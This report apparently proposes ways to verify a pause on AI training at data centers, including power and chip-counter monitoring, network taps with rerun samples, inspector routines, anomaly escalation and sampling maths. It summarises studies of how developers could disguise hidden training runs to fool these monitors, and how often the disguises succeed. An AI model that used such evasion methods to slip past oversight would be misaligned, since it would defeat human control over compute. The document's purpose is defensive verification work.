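While twelve of Site A's halls are idle, the other two still run 1,000 racks, or 72,000 accelerators, for customers. If 70 of those racks began a hidden run, a resident inspector walking the aisle would notice nothing. Instruments can help her by measuring how the racks draw electricity or what data they send one another. Job records and copies of network traffic can show what the racks computed, if she can check that they are genuine.

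### What sets training apart

Inference runs an input through the model, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the correction for each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer update then applies the corrections. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

In a large training run, the accelerators also work in step. They calculate at high power, draw roughly 30 percent less while they exchange corrections, and then repeat the cycle, often about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because servers add and drop customers' requests all the time.

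### Tests on single chips

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It was almost as accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, so a slower and cheaper probe might be enough.

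The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the traces for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the one that mixed small training updates into a stream of inference. Adding a rule based on the optimizer's dip in power raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

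Accelerators have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, so reading them requires no extra equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their software told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. Its worst results, 43 to 87 percent, came against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied the software.

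The counters' weakness is that their readings pass through software the developer controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents anyone from forging the readings. The inspectors' own probe would avoid this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

A small error rate would also produce many false alarms at Site A. If the software wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the site's 72,000 running accelerators, there would be about 2,200 false flags at any moment, compared with 5,040 accelerators in a hidden training run on 70 racks. Inspectors could probably still find the run if the false flags were scattered, since the software would flag whole racks for weeks during training. But false flags may come in clusters, because one unusual customer job could trigger them on thousands of accelerators at once.

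### Comparing a chip with its declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check whether a chip's work looks like what the developer declared, rather than whether it looks like training. Inspectors first record the current the chip draws during each kind of permitted work. Software learns the patterns in those recordings and raises an alarm when later readings depart from them. The software needs no examples of training, so inspectors don't have to guess how a developer might disguise a training run.

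In a test on one H200 with a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring all of Site A's running accelerators would produce about 8,200 false alarms an hour. But the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the test provides little evidence about a busy server, where the rate could be higher or lower.

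The method depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, and inspectors will notice. It is more dangerous if the developer manages to train a model during the recording, because the monitor may then classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and repeat them over several days. In one check, software given a short recording from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Inspectors also need control tests, in which they run some training themselves and check that the monitor flags it. Kimpson found that the monitor also flags a run that discards every update, so a test during a pause need not leave a trained model behind. The tests should include well-disguised training, because a faulty monitor may catch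 only the obvious kind.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the same experiment, ordinary non-AI calculations kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time.

### Power meters on racks and halls

Monitoring every accelerator would take 72,000 probes, so inspectors would prefer to meter whole racks or halls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this approach on simulated data. Their software looks for the rhythm of training in a five-minute power trace and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of traces. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

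Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the software. The best version hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute traces, but over a full day the software caught 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the developer also needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model this way.

These results depend on conditions that matter at Site A. In the simulations, training took at least a fifth of the power that went to computing, whereas a hidden run on 70 of 1,000 racks would take 7 percent. Inspectors would do better with a meter on each rack, because a hidden run would account for most of the power drawn by each rack it used. The software searched for rhythms between about one cycle every three seconds and 1.7 cycles a second, so detecting a run with ten-second steps would require a wider search and longer recordings.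 Batteries between the rack and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, and some operators install them to protect the grid. The meter then has to go between the rack and the battery.

Inspectors can also estimate from electricity use how much computing the machines could have done. In their paper on covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy on an Nvidia A100. One job in each pair contained hidden work, in some cases as much as 41 percent of the chip's capacity, that couldn't be detected from the energy total. In the theoretical worst case, hidden work could reach 116 percent of capacity, because it can use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one.

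Re-running the declared work on a trusted machine shows how much energy it should have used, and lowers the worst case to 34 percent. Further restrictions, including assumptions about the kind of hidden work, lower it to 5.9 percent. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that this figure carries over from one chip to a site, but if it did, it would equal 59 of the 1,000 running racks, below the 70 that inspectors need to catch. Both lower figures require knowing the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to check that independently.

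### Traffic between racks

Training also produces far more network traffic than serving does. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model with a step every ten seconds, a training rack sends about 500,000 times as much data as one serving text to customers. But heavy traffic doesn't prove that a rack is training, because a developer may split a large model across several racks to serve it.

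Inspectors have to measure this traffic inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, explains that the exchange of corrections stays on the internal network, where nobody outside can observe it. The traffic that crosses the site boundary, such as downloaded data or saved checkpoints, is small and easy to hide.

Network switches already count the data passing through each port, but the developer runs the switches. An independent count needs optical splitters, which divert some of the light in a fiber to the inspectors' own equipment. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether splitters work reliably on the fastest links between racks. If inspectors have already limited the network speed between racks, they can avoid those links and just confirm that the limit still holds.

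### Job and billing records

Scheduler records typically show a training job occupying a fixed block of machines for days or weeks, saving checkpoints and sending few responses to customers. Ansari rates the use of provider metadata and billing records as deployable now, since cloud companies already collect them to charge customers and detect fraud. Ansari also reviews earlier research in which software identified AI training from cluster measurements with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to hide it.

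The developer could falsify its records, so inspectors have to check them against other evidence. Suppose each of the 1,000 racks can produce 100,000 tokens a second, or 100 million in total. If customers received only 80 million a second while the meters showed every rack at full power, about 200 racks' worth of work would be unexplained. Inspectors would need a measured rate for each model the developer serves, because a rack produces far fewer tokens with a large model than with a small one.

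### Recording traffic for later checks

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a stronger check. Inspectors would hold tamper-evident records of everything that enters or leaves the machines, then have random samples of the recorded work repeated. The design is for two rival governments that don't trust each other's chips, but a developer and an inspectorate could also use it.

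The racks are divided into groups of a few hundred accelerators, and each group connects to the outside only through a monitored link. At Site A, four racks would make a group of 288 accelerators, so the 1,000 running racks would make 250 groups. The fast connections used to split a model across racks run only within a group.

A device called a network tap sits on each group's outside link and calculates a short code, called a hash, from each batch of traffic. Any change to the data would produce a completely different hash, so once the inspectors have the hash, the developer is committed to that traffic. Nobody can work back from a hash to the traffic, so the inspectors can hold the hashes without reading customers' messages.

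The developer keeps the traffic itself. If each rack's link to the rest of the site carries at most 10 megabits a second, the 1,000 racks produce at most 108 terabytes a day, which is manageable to store.

The checking happens in a sealed-off room at the site whose only network connections are a few controlled links. The room contains at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers. The developer, the inspectorate and a third party each trust a different one. Every input goes to every cluster, and no result leaves the room unless the clusters' results agree.

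### One request, from tap to verdict

Suppose a customer asks the developer's chatbot to summarize a contract.

1. The request enters a group of racks, the model writes a summary, and the summary goes out over the same link.
2. An optical splitter copies the light in the fiber to the tap. The tap hashes the traffic in batches, without knowing where the customer's request begins or ends.
3. The hashes travel to both the inspectorate and the developer, which record when they arrived. The developer recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to be sure that the tap sends nothing else.
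4. The developer stores the traffic and writes a manifest, an index of what each stretch of traffic contained. It also logs how the model ran, including how many requests the machines processed together.
5. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, including one from this request, and sends its choice into the checking room over a one-way link.
6. The developer supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entry and the log. Each cluster recalculates the hash.
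7. Each cluster repeats the calculation, using the declared model and settings. A fast accelerator does the heavy work without being given the original summary, so it cannot simply copy it. A much simpler computer then compares the two.
8. The clusters check that the work was inference and that the model was a permitted one. If all three agree, the inspectorate learns only that the sample passed.

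If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails the check. If a summary comes out differently, the cause could be a false log, a technical fault or undeclared work, so people have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the three clusters disagree.

A passed sample shows that the declared work happened, but the racks might also have done other work. The draft therefore calls for comparing the total computing and memory that the declared work needed with what the machines could provide. Inspectors can also fill a machine's memory with random data and demand pieces of it back at short notice. A machine that returns them correctly and quickly has little memory left for a hidden model.

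The small groups also help, because a large run would have to send corrections through the taps. A run confined to 288 accelerators would need more than 85 years to match a three-month run on 100,000 accelerators, and more than four years to match one on Site C's 5,040.

Data can bypass the taps by radio, sound or signals on the power lines. The draft proposes shielding, filters and jammers to keep these channels below a few kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder.

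### Can a trusted machine repeat the calculation?

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Two machines that both run the same request correctly might therefore produce different summaries. The draft argues that the developer can prevent this by recording the exact weights, hardware type, software versions, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. The draft's author has used this method to reproduce a small open model's calculations exactly.

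A commenter on the draft objected that all software on the cluster would have to behave predictably, and that any update could break this. The author replied that popular inference software already gives repeatable results. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. For a pause, inference matters more, because it makes up most of the permitted work. Training would need to be repeatable only if the pause allowed small training jobs.

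Another commenter worried that false alarms would lead inspectors to ignore real ones. That concern is most serious for the draft's broader proposals, such as having AI systems judge whether customers use a model for forbidden purposes. Checking whether a response came from a listed model is much more clear-cut.

Cryptographic proofs might one day replace the trusted clusters, but they still take a lot of computation. In one experiment, an A100 GPU took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

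### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognize

Generating attempts in reinforcement learning is inference, so a developer can do it on some racks and update the weights on others. The racks that generate attempts never run a backward pass or an optimizer update, so a probe measuring their electric current might record nothing unusual. There may be only a few racks that update the weights.

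None of the 2026 experiments on power and chip counters included reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since mixing small updates into inference was the most effective disguise against both single-chip classifiers. Kimpson and colleagues also tested only runs in which the accelerators wait for one another at every step, which reinforcement learning doesn't require.

Rerunning samples of the work would help inspectors detect reinforcement learning if they had recorded a hash of every permitted model's weights when the pause began. Reinforcement learning normally loads updated weights repeatedly onto the racks that generate responses, so those responses would no longer match the registered model's. The same check would distinguish paused models from permitted ones in a pause like OpenAI's.

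The developer could still use an unchanged, permitted model to generate attempts at tasks, then train another model on them elsewhere. These attempts would go to a scoring program instead of a customer, often hundreds for the same task. Inspectors can look for that pattern, but honest customers who test a model produce it too. Inspectors also need a complete count of accelerators, because the developer could run the other model's training updates on any that were missed.

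### Installing and checking the instruments

The developer's technicians can do most of the wiring while a resident inspector watches. At Site A they would fit a meter to each of the 1,000 running racks and a tap to each of the 250 groups. The inspectors could move a smaller set of current probes among randomly chosen accelerators, as long as they had reference recordings for the work each accelerator was doing.

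Somebody has to guard the equipment from then on. The draft assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters, and which devices they touch. The resident inspector can trace the fibers to check that none bypasses a tap, and trace the power cables to check that nobody has put a battery on the wrong side of a meter.

The inspector can check some parts directly. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so she can check it for tampering with a microscope. Chips are much harder to vet, so the design relies on comparing results from different suppliers' machines. Parts that need closer examination should be easy to swap, so she can take randomly chosen ones to a laboratory.

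The resident can calibrate a power meter by clamping a second meter around the same cable and comparing the readings. For the chip probes, she witnesses the reference recordings and runs the control tests. A new model or major software update may require new recordings. Kimpson did not test how this work grows when a developer serves many models, and it could become one of the resident's largest tasks.

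### How close are these tools to use?

| Method | Equipment for the 1,000 running racks | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and billing records | Access to the developer's systems | Records that companies already keep | Proof that the records are complete |
| Built-in chip counters | None | Software tested on nine kinds of chip | Protection against forged readings |
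| Current probes on chips | 72,000, or a smaller movable set | Tests on one accelerator | Tests on clusters and varied customer work |
| Power meters on racks | 1,000 fast meters | Suitable meters and simulated results | Tests in a working data center |
| Traffic meters between racks | Splitters and counters on the links | Counters in the developer's switches | Proven splitters for the fastest links |
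| Taps and repeated samples | 250 taps and three small clusters | Most components, and exact repetition of a small model's work | A complete system that has survived attack tests |

Researchers disagree about how long it will take to fill these gaps. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a system that can be installed on existing AI hardware in weeks or months, in principle with off-the-shelf parts. The target cost is below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya reports that about 40 people at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a first version, in which devices added to existing data centers check a developer's declarations. They thought small demonstrations with ordinary components could be fairly realistic, but nacicankaya also describes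 the field as tiny and short of money and engineers.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious, expecting that a determined state could get around both built-in and external devices until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of those chips into use would take another four years.

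Part of the disagreement comes from discussing different equipment. Meters and taps can be added to existing machines, while a new chip has to be designed, manufactured and sold. The more optimistic case also depends on several components that nobody has yet combined. The draft says, for example, that nobody has built a tamper-resistant version of the device needed to remove hidden signals from network traffic, and it does not cover how to install the whole system securely.

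Simpler equipment might be good enough to monitor a private company under a domestic pause, because a company has fewer resources than a hostile government and its employees can report it to the authorities. However, nobody has tested such equipment against a company's best engineers either.

If a pause began this month, inspectors could read job records, meter the racks and slow the network between them, but they could not yet rely on taps and repeated samples. A developer that expects to promise a pause could help by installing the full system in one hall beforehand and paying outsiders to try to defeat it.

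## The daily work of a resident inspector and the handling of anomalies

Site A needs resident inspectors to read the records from its seals, cameras and meters, walk the halls, and find out why a reading looks wrong. The routine, deadlines and powers below are illustrative and based partly on nuclear practice.

### Three kinds of work

Planned inspections are the core of the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026). At a data center, the equivalents would be seal checks, recounts and meter calibrations. The NRC asks its inspectors to choose "smart" samples, meaning the equipment and activities that pose the greatest risk, instead of random ones. That suits a plant whose owner also wants the equipment to work. A developer hiding a run would keep it away from the places inspectors were likely to choose, so much of the selection at Site A has to be random.

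Residents also keep up with the general state of the plant. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) has them walk through the control room, read logs several times a week, attend the operators' meetings and tour the buildings. It allows 754 hours a year for this at a site with one reactor, or about three hours per working day. If a question takes more than about half an hour, the resident switches to a formal inspection. Nearly all of this would work at a data center. The NRC doesn't require residents to document status checks in inspection reports, but at Site A they should log everything, because continuity of knowledge depends on the record.

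The third kind of work is responding to events. Under the NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), the resident collects the first facts, usually in less than 15 minutes, and NRC managers decide whether to send a team. At Site A the events would be fires, leaks, power failures and broken seals. The NRC's checks on radiation and reactor cooling would have no counterpart there.

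### A day shift at Site A

1. 7:00, handover. The night inspector lists the unresolved anomalies, the seals that anyone has opened and the people now inside sealed halls.
2. 7:20, overnight alarms. The resident gives each alarm a number and a deadline, and deals first with any that involve missing records.
3. 8:00, operators' meeting. She hears which repairs, deliveries and software changes the developer plans for the day, and chooses which to witness.
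4. 8:45, patrol. A computer draws her route after the meeting, so nobody can prepare for it. Today it includes two idle halls, one running hall and a storeroom. She looks for new cables, warm air behind idle racks and equipment that isn't on the plans. Her escort learns each stop on the way.
5. 10:30, seal checks. The 12 idle halls have 96 door and hatch seals and 1,200 breaker seals. At two minutes each she can check 60 in two hours, so a full round takes about 22 working days. The daily draw should include some seals she has already checked, or the developer would know which ones it could safely break until the next round.
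6. 1:00, witnessed maintenance. She watches a repair in an idle hall, from the first seal check to the new seals.
7. 2:30, the gate. She compares serial numbers with the shipping papers and opens a few crates. At one failure in 200 a month, about 16 broken accelerators leave the running halls each working day, and she checks them into the locked store.
8. 4:00, second meeting. She puts the day's questions to the operators, who can add their own account to the record.
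9. 4:30, log and handover. The log gives times, places, names, seal numbers and open anomalies, along with a running total of computing that nobody could verify. She corrects mistakes by adding an entry, never by deleting one, and sends a copy to the inspectorate.

Inspections have to take place at varying times of day and night. The NRC expects at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, on weekends and on holidays, at times the plant cannot predict. That covers less than 1 percent of those off-hours, which is far too little to monitor an AI pause.

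### A ladder for anomalies

An inspector who sees something odd should follow a fixed series of steps, each more serious than the last, rather than ignore it or accuse anyone. The table shows one such series beside the steps the IAEA took with North Korea, as described in its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

| Step | At Site A | Who decides | North Korea, 1992–93 |
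|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request an explanation and the records behind it | Resident | Requests for clarification and operating records |
| Recheck | Repeat the reading with a second instrument | Resident | More samples |
| Widen the sample | Check other racks, other halls and older records | Resident, with visiting specialists | Visits to two more sites, then a request for a special inspection |
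| Freeze the equipment | Stop anyone from using or altering it | Resident or duty officer, depending on its size | No equivalent |
| Report | Send the evidence to the authority named in the pause order or agreement | Head of the inspectorate | Report to the IAEA's board |
| Declare that compliance cannot be confirmed | Publish the finding and the amount of computing in doubt | Inspectorate's governing board | Board's finding of 1 April 1993 |

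The inspector can skip steps if evidence might disappear.

The deadline for freezing equipment should depend on how much computing it could do toward a breach. Under the lower threshold, the smallest breach takes about 454,000 accelerator-days. If inspectors must freeze equipment before it could have done a tenth of that, they would have 30 hours for one idle hall of 36,000 accelerators, two and a half hours for all 12 idle halls, and nine days for 70 racks. That time runs from the last moment the inspectors can vouch for, which may be well before anyone noticed a problem. If the unverified total reaches half the smallest breach, the governing board should decide whether the inspectorate can still confirm compliance.

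### What a resident may order

A resident inspector should be able to order the developer, on her own authority, to preserve records, hold a shipment at the gate, keep idle hardware switched off, and disconnect up to ten running racks from the network for 24 hours, provided the contract or statute grants her these powers. Ten racks are one percent of the site's running capacity, so a mistaken order would disrupt little of the developer's work. A larger freeze needs the approval of the inspectorate's duty officer, whom she can reach at any hour. The developer's technicians carry out the orders, because an inspector who throws the wrong switch could damage equipment or injure someone.

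Orders should be in writing and specify the equipment, the reason and an expiry time. The NRC warns its inspectors that plant staff may take even a casual remark as an instruction. It also tells them never to demand entry to the restricted part of a control room. If operators refuse entry, the inspector takes the request to the plant's management and informs her own managers. A resident inspector who is refused entry at Site A should do the same and log the refusal as an anomaly.

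The inspector tells the developer's site manager and the duty officer about each anomaly within an hour. If the developer could erase the evidence, she copies it before telling the site manager. The government, or whoever the developer made its promise to, learns of the anomaly no later than the reporting step.

### Finding a violation and failing to exclude one

The North Korean case began in July 1992, when inspectors' samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium production. In September, North Korea let IAEA officials see only the visible part of a building they suspected held nuclear waste. Later information indicated that the building had another level below ground.

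In February 1993 the IAEA's director general asked North Korea for a special inspection, which is one that exceeds the routine number of inspections or covers places or information not normally open to inspectors. The IAEA may make one when its information, including the state's explanations, isn't enough for it to do its job. North Korea refused, saying in part that the sites were military. The IAEA's board called access "essential and urgent", and in March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

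On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying inspectors access. It separately found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had diverted any.

During a pause, inspectors need to be able to report either that they have evidence of a violation, such as new checkpoints of a paused model, or that they lack the evidence to rule one out. If they could report only proven violations, a developer could protect itself by destroying records. But an accident, such as a fire that ruins the cameras, can also leave inspectors unable to rule out a violation, so the second kind of finding should state the cause and shouldn't bring an automatic penalty. Refusing access should count as a violation in itself.

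Nine months passed between the first inconsistency and the board's findings, long enough for a developer to finish three consecutive three-month training runs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under its additional protocols, agreements that make such investigations politically easier. A pause agreement should likewise make widening the sample a routine step that needs no vote.

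### A broken seal after an emergency repair

A coolant hose bursts in an idle hall at 2:10 a.m. The repair crew breaks the door seals, closes a valve and calls the resident on duty, who arrives at 3:00. The crew may have done only what it says it did, but someone could also stage a leak to get inside and remove accelerators or connect racks to another power source.

The resident stays out of the way until the leak stops, then asks each technician separately what happened. If the repair was genuine, the leak alarm should come before the electronic seal's record of the door opening, and the pictures should show the crew working on one row. The breaker seals should be intact and the row's electricity meter unchanged. Someone could fake the leak alarm, so the other evidence matters more. She keeps the burst hose for examination, recounts the row's ten racks and reseals the door. If all the evidence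 is consistent, she can close the anomaly by the end of the morning.

If pictures are missing or the door opened before the alarm, inspectors have to recount all 500 racks. That takes about a day and a half and could overrun the 30-hour deadline, so the resident has the hall's main power feed locked off and seals it before the recount starts. This keeps the amount of computing in doubt from growing.

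### A camera outage of six hours

Suppose all 20 cameras in an idle hall stop sending pictures at 11:00 p.m. and start again at 5:00 a.m. The most likely innocent explanation is a failed network switch. In that case, the cameras kept recording, and the resident inspector can fill the whole gap by copying the pictures from the cameras' internal storage.

If the cameras recorded nothing, a faulty software update may have crashed them all. The inspectorate can test this by installing the same update on a spare camera. The inspector should be more suspicious if the outage coincided with a delivery or with work on the hall's cables. If the door and breaker seals are intact and the meters are unchanged, the racks almost certainly stayed off. Without that evidence, she has to assume that the hall did up to 9,000 accelerator-days of work, or 2 percent of the smallest breach.

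The inspector should copy the logs within 24 hours, before the equipment overwrites them, and explain the outage within a week. If she can't, she adds the 9,000 accelerator-days to the unverified total. An outage in all 12 idle halls would be far more serious, because six unverified hours would add 108,000 accelerator-days, almost a quarter of the smallest breach. The inspectors would have to freeze the halls by 1:30 a.m.

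Cameras can also fail because nobody is allowed to service them. North Korea refused IAEA inspectors access to their cameras from the summer of 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that autumn that Hans Blix, the agency's head, believed the cameras had run out of film and electricity. A pause agreement should treat refusing to allow camera maintenance as refusing access.

### A hall that draws too much power

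One morning, the work declared for a running hall should draw 56 megawatts, but the meter shows 66. The extra 10 megawatts could power 71 racks, just enough for a hidden run that breaches the lower threshold. The cause may also be innocent, such as customers sending longer requests, a new model working the chips harder, or an error in the meter.

*Resolution of Alarms for Loss of Bulk Nuclear Material* (Eggers and Davenport, 1982) describes two ways to resolve an alarm at a nuclear plant: verify the size of the apparent loss, and look for accidental or deliberate errors in the accounts. At an AI data center, the resident inspector compares the power meter with the coolant readings, then recalculates how much power the declared jobs should have used.

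If the excess is real, the inspector checks the rack meters to see whether all 500 racks are drawing an extra 20 kilowatts each or 71 supposedly idle ones are running at full power. An even spread suggests that the estimate was wrong, but a careful developer could also produce one by dividing hidden work among all the racks. She therefore has the operators run the declared job on one rack while she measures its power draw. If the excess is concentrated in a few racks, she examines their job records, their network traffic and how their power draw varies over time.

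The freeze deadline is nine days after the excess began, so she first looks through the stored readings to find out when that was. If it began a week ago, she has two days left. Freezing 71 racks requires the duty officer's approval and time to move customers to other machines. Technicians then disconnect the racks from the network but leave the power on, because switching them off would erase their working memory.

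US rules for plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium make a similar exception. *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (eCFR, 1987) requires plants to suspend the related operations after an alarm for a large loss, unless stopping them would make the alarm harder to resolve. Continuous processes may run for another 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records.

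### False alarms

Most alarms at Site A will not be caused by violations. The same federal rules generally require plants to investigate a discrepancy larger than three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of a measurement error). If errors follow the usual bell curve, 0.27 percent of readings will exceed that limit by chance. One daily reading from each of 1,000 rack meters would then produce 2.7 false alarms a day, or nearly 1,000 in a year-long pause. Closing them at half an hour each would take about 80 minutes a day. A limit of two standard deviations would produce about 46 false alarms a day, which would take 23 hours to close.

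Inspectors can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second reading. If an alarm requires a rack to cross the three-standard-deviation threshold two days in a row, and the errors are independent, chance alone would cause about three alarms a year. The extra day matters little for a hidden run that lasts months. A faulty meter would still set off repeated alarms, so the resident should replace it with a spare before sending it for repair.

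A monitoring regime that cannot resolve its alarms loses credibility with everyone who relies on it. If 200 alarms are unresolved, a real violation looks like all the others, and the developer can trigger more harmless alarms to hide it. The developer can also dismiss a genuine finding as another glitch, and outsiders cannot tell whether the alarms indicate cheating or faulty meters.

The eCFR rules set a useful standard for closing an alarm. Staff must find a clerical or calculation error that clearly caused it, identify another cause, or show that no material is missing. If an alarm stays open past its deadline, the plant must telephone the NRC, normally within 24 hours. At Site A, overdue alarms should escalate automatically, and the inspectorate should publish how many alarms are open, closed and overdue.

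Even properly closed alarms can form a pattern. The NRC leaves minor findings to the plant's owner to track, and its *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) schedules a review of trends twice a year. During a pause, the inspectors should track minor findings themselves and review them every month. Five burst hoses in the same row, each on a night when the cameras failed, would justify a full recount, even though a single burst hose is an ordinary repair.

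## How much inspection is needed to rule out a hidden run

No affordable amount of inspection can guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden run. Whoever sets up the inspectorate has to decide the smallest run that matters, how soon inspectors must notice it, and what chance of missing it is acceptable. The IAEA makes the same three choices for nuclear material.

The first choice is the amount of material that matters, which the IAEA measures in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The second choice, timeliness, is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months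 for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The third choice is the detection probability, commonly 90, 50 or 20 percent depending on how much assurance the agency wants from a check.

According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, inspectors aimed to detect a sudden removal of separated plutonium within a month, although the agency estimated that a state could convert the plutonium for use in a weapon in less time. If inspectors enforcing an AI pause were likewise allowed more time to detect a hidden run than a developer needed to complete it, they might discover the run only after it had finished.

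### From a forbidden run to a number of racks

In a pause, the significant quantity is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions and multiplications, in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes forbidding runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The calculations here use two larger runs, of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

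Suppose each accelerator can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, a rack of 72 accelerators does

72 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

A 30-day run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 670 racks, or 9 percent of the example developer's 7,770. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period needs about 67. The smallest breach used in earlier calculations, 70 racks for three months, comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

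The number of racks a run needs depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. A number format that doubled the chips' speed would halve the racks needed for the larger run, to 335. Inspectors should plan for the most efficient training the developer could plausibly manage, because overestimating the racks it needs would lead to too few checks.

### How many racks to check

Inspectors don't have to find the whole run, since one rack caught training is enough to expose it. Suppose the developer has declared N racks, d of them are in the hidden run, and inspectors pick n at random. Each rack in the run has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The run goes unnoticed only if all d racks escape, and the probability of that is about (1 − n/N)^d. If P is the detection probability the inspectors want, they set this expression equal to 1 − P and solve for n:

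n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

The IAEA uses the same formula to decide how many containers or fuel assemblies to check. The formula slightly overstates the number needed, which is harmless. With N = 7,770 and P = 95 percent, inspectors have to check about 35 racks to catch the larger run and 340 to catch the smaller.

| Size of a 30-day run | Racks in the run | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
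|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 670 | 9 | 27 | 35 | 54 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 67 | 80 | 263 | 340 | 517 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 | 733 | 2,179 | 2,706 | 3,746 |

The number of checks needed depends far more on the size of the run than on the degree of certainty. Raising certainty from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more checks, while lowering the size limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ takes ten times as many. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to check a third of all the racks.

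These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a rack in the hidden run when they check it. The IAEA treats the chance of recognition as a separate quantity, the identification probability. If it is only 50 percent, inspectors need to check twice as many racks, about 70 for the larger run and 680 for the smaller. For a 67-rack run, if it is below about 4.4 percent, even checking every rack would give less than a 95 percent chance of detecting the run.

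Doubling the sample helps only if the misses are independent. Suppose the developer disguises its training in a way that has a 50 percent chance of evading the inspectors' software, and uses the same disguise everywhere. If it works on one rack, it works on all of them, so the detection probability can't rise above 50 percent however many racks the inspectors check. They would do better to add a different kind of check, such as rerunning a sample of the recorded work.

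For a given run size and detection probability, the formula gives the same sampling share for every group of racks. For the 67-rack run, that share is 4.4 percent, or 263 of the 6,000 idle racks at Site A, 44 of the 1,000 running ones, and 34 of the 770 at Sites B and C. A developer gains nothing by splitting the run among the groups, because each rack is still equally likely to be sampled. Splitting defeats checks that respond only above some threshold, such as a power balance, but random sampling has no threshold. If the check on running racks is weaker, inspectors can double that group's sample to 88 and leave the others unchanged.

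### How often to check

A check of what a rack is doing says nothing about last week, so inspectors also have to be there at the right time. If they visit on random days, on average once every t days, the chance of a visit on any given day is 1/t. A run of T days escapes every visit with probability (1 − 1/t)^T, which is close to e^(−T/t), where e is about 2.718. The chance that at least one visit falls within the run is therefore

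1 − e^(−T/t).

For a 95 percent chance that at least one visit falls within a 30-day run, inspectors need to visit at random about every ten days on average, or 36 times a year. Visits on fixed dates 30 days apart would always fall within such a run, but the developer would know when to stop it.

The table applies the formula to a run of 10²⁶ operations at three speeds, assuming the work divides perfectly among the racks.

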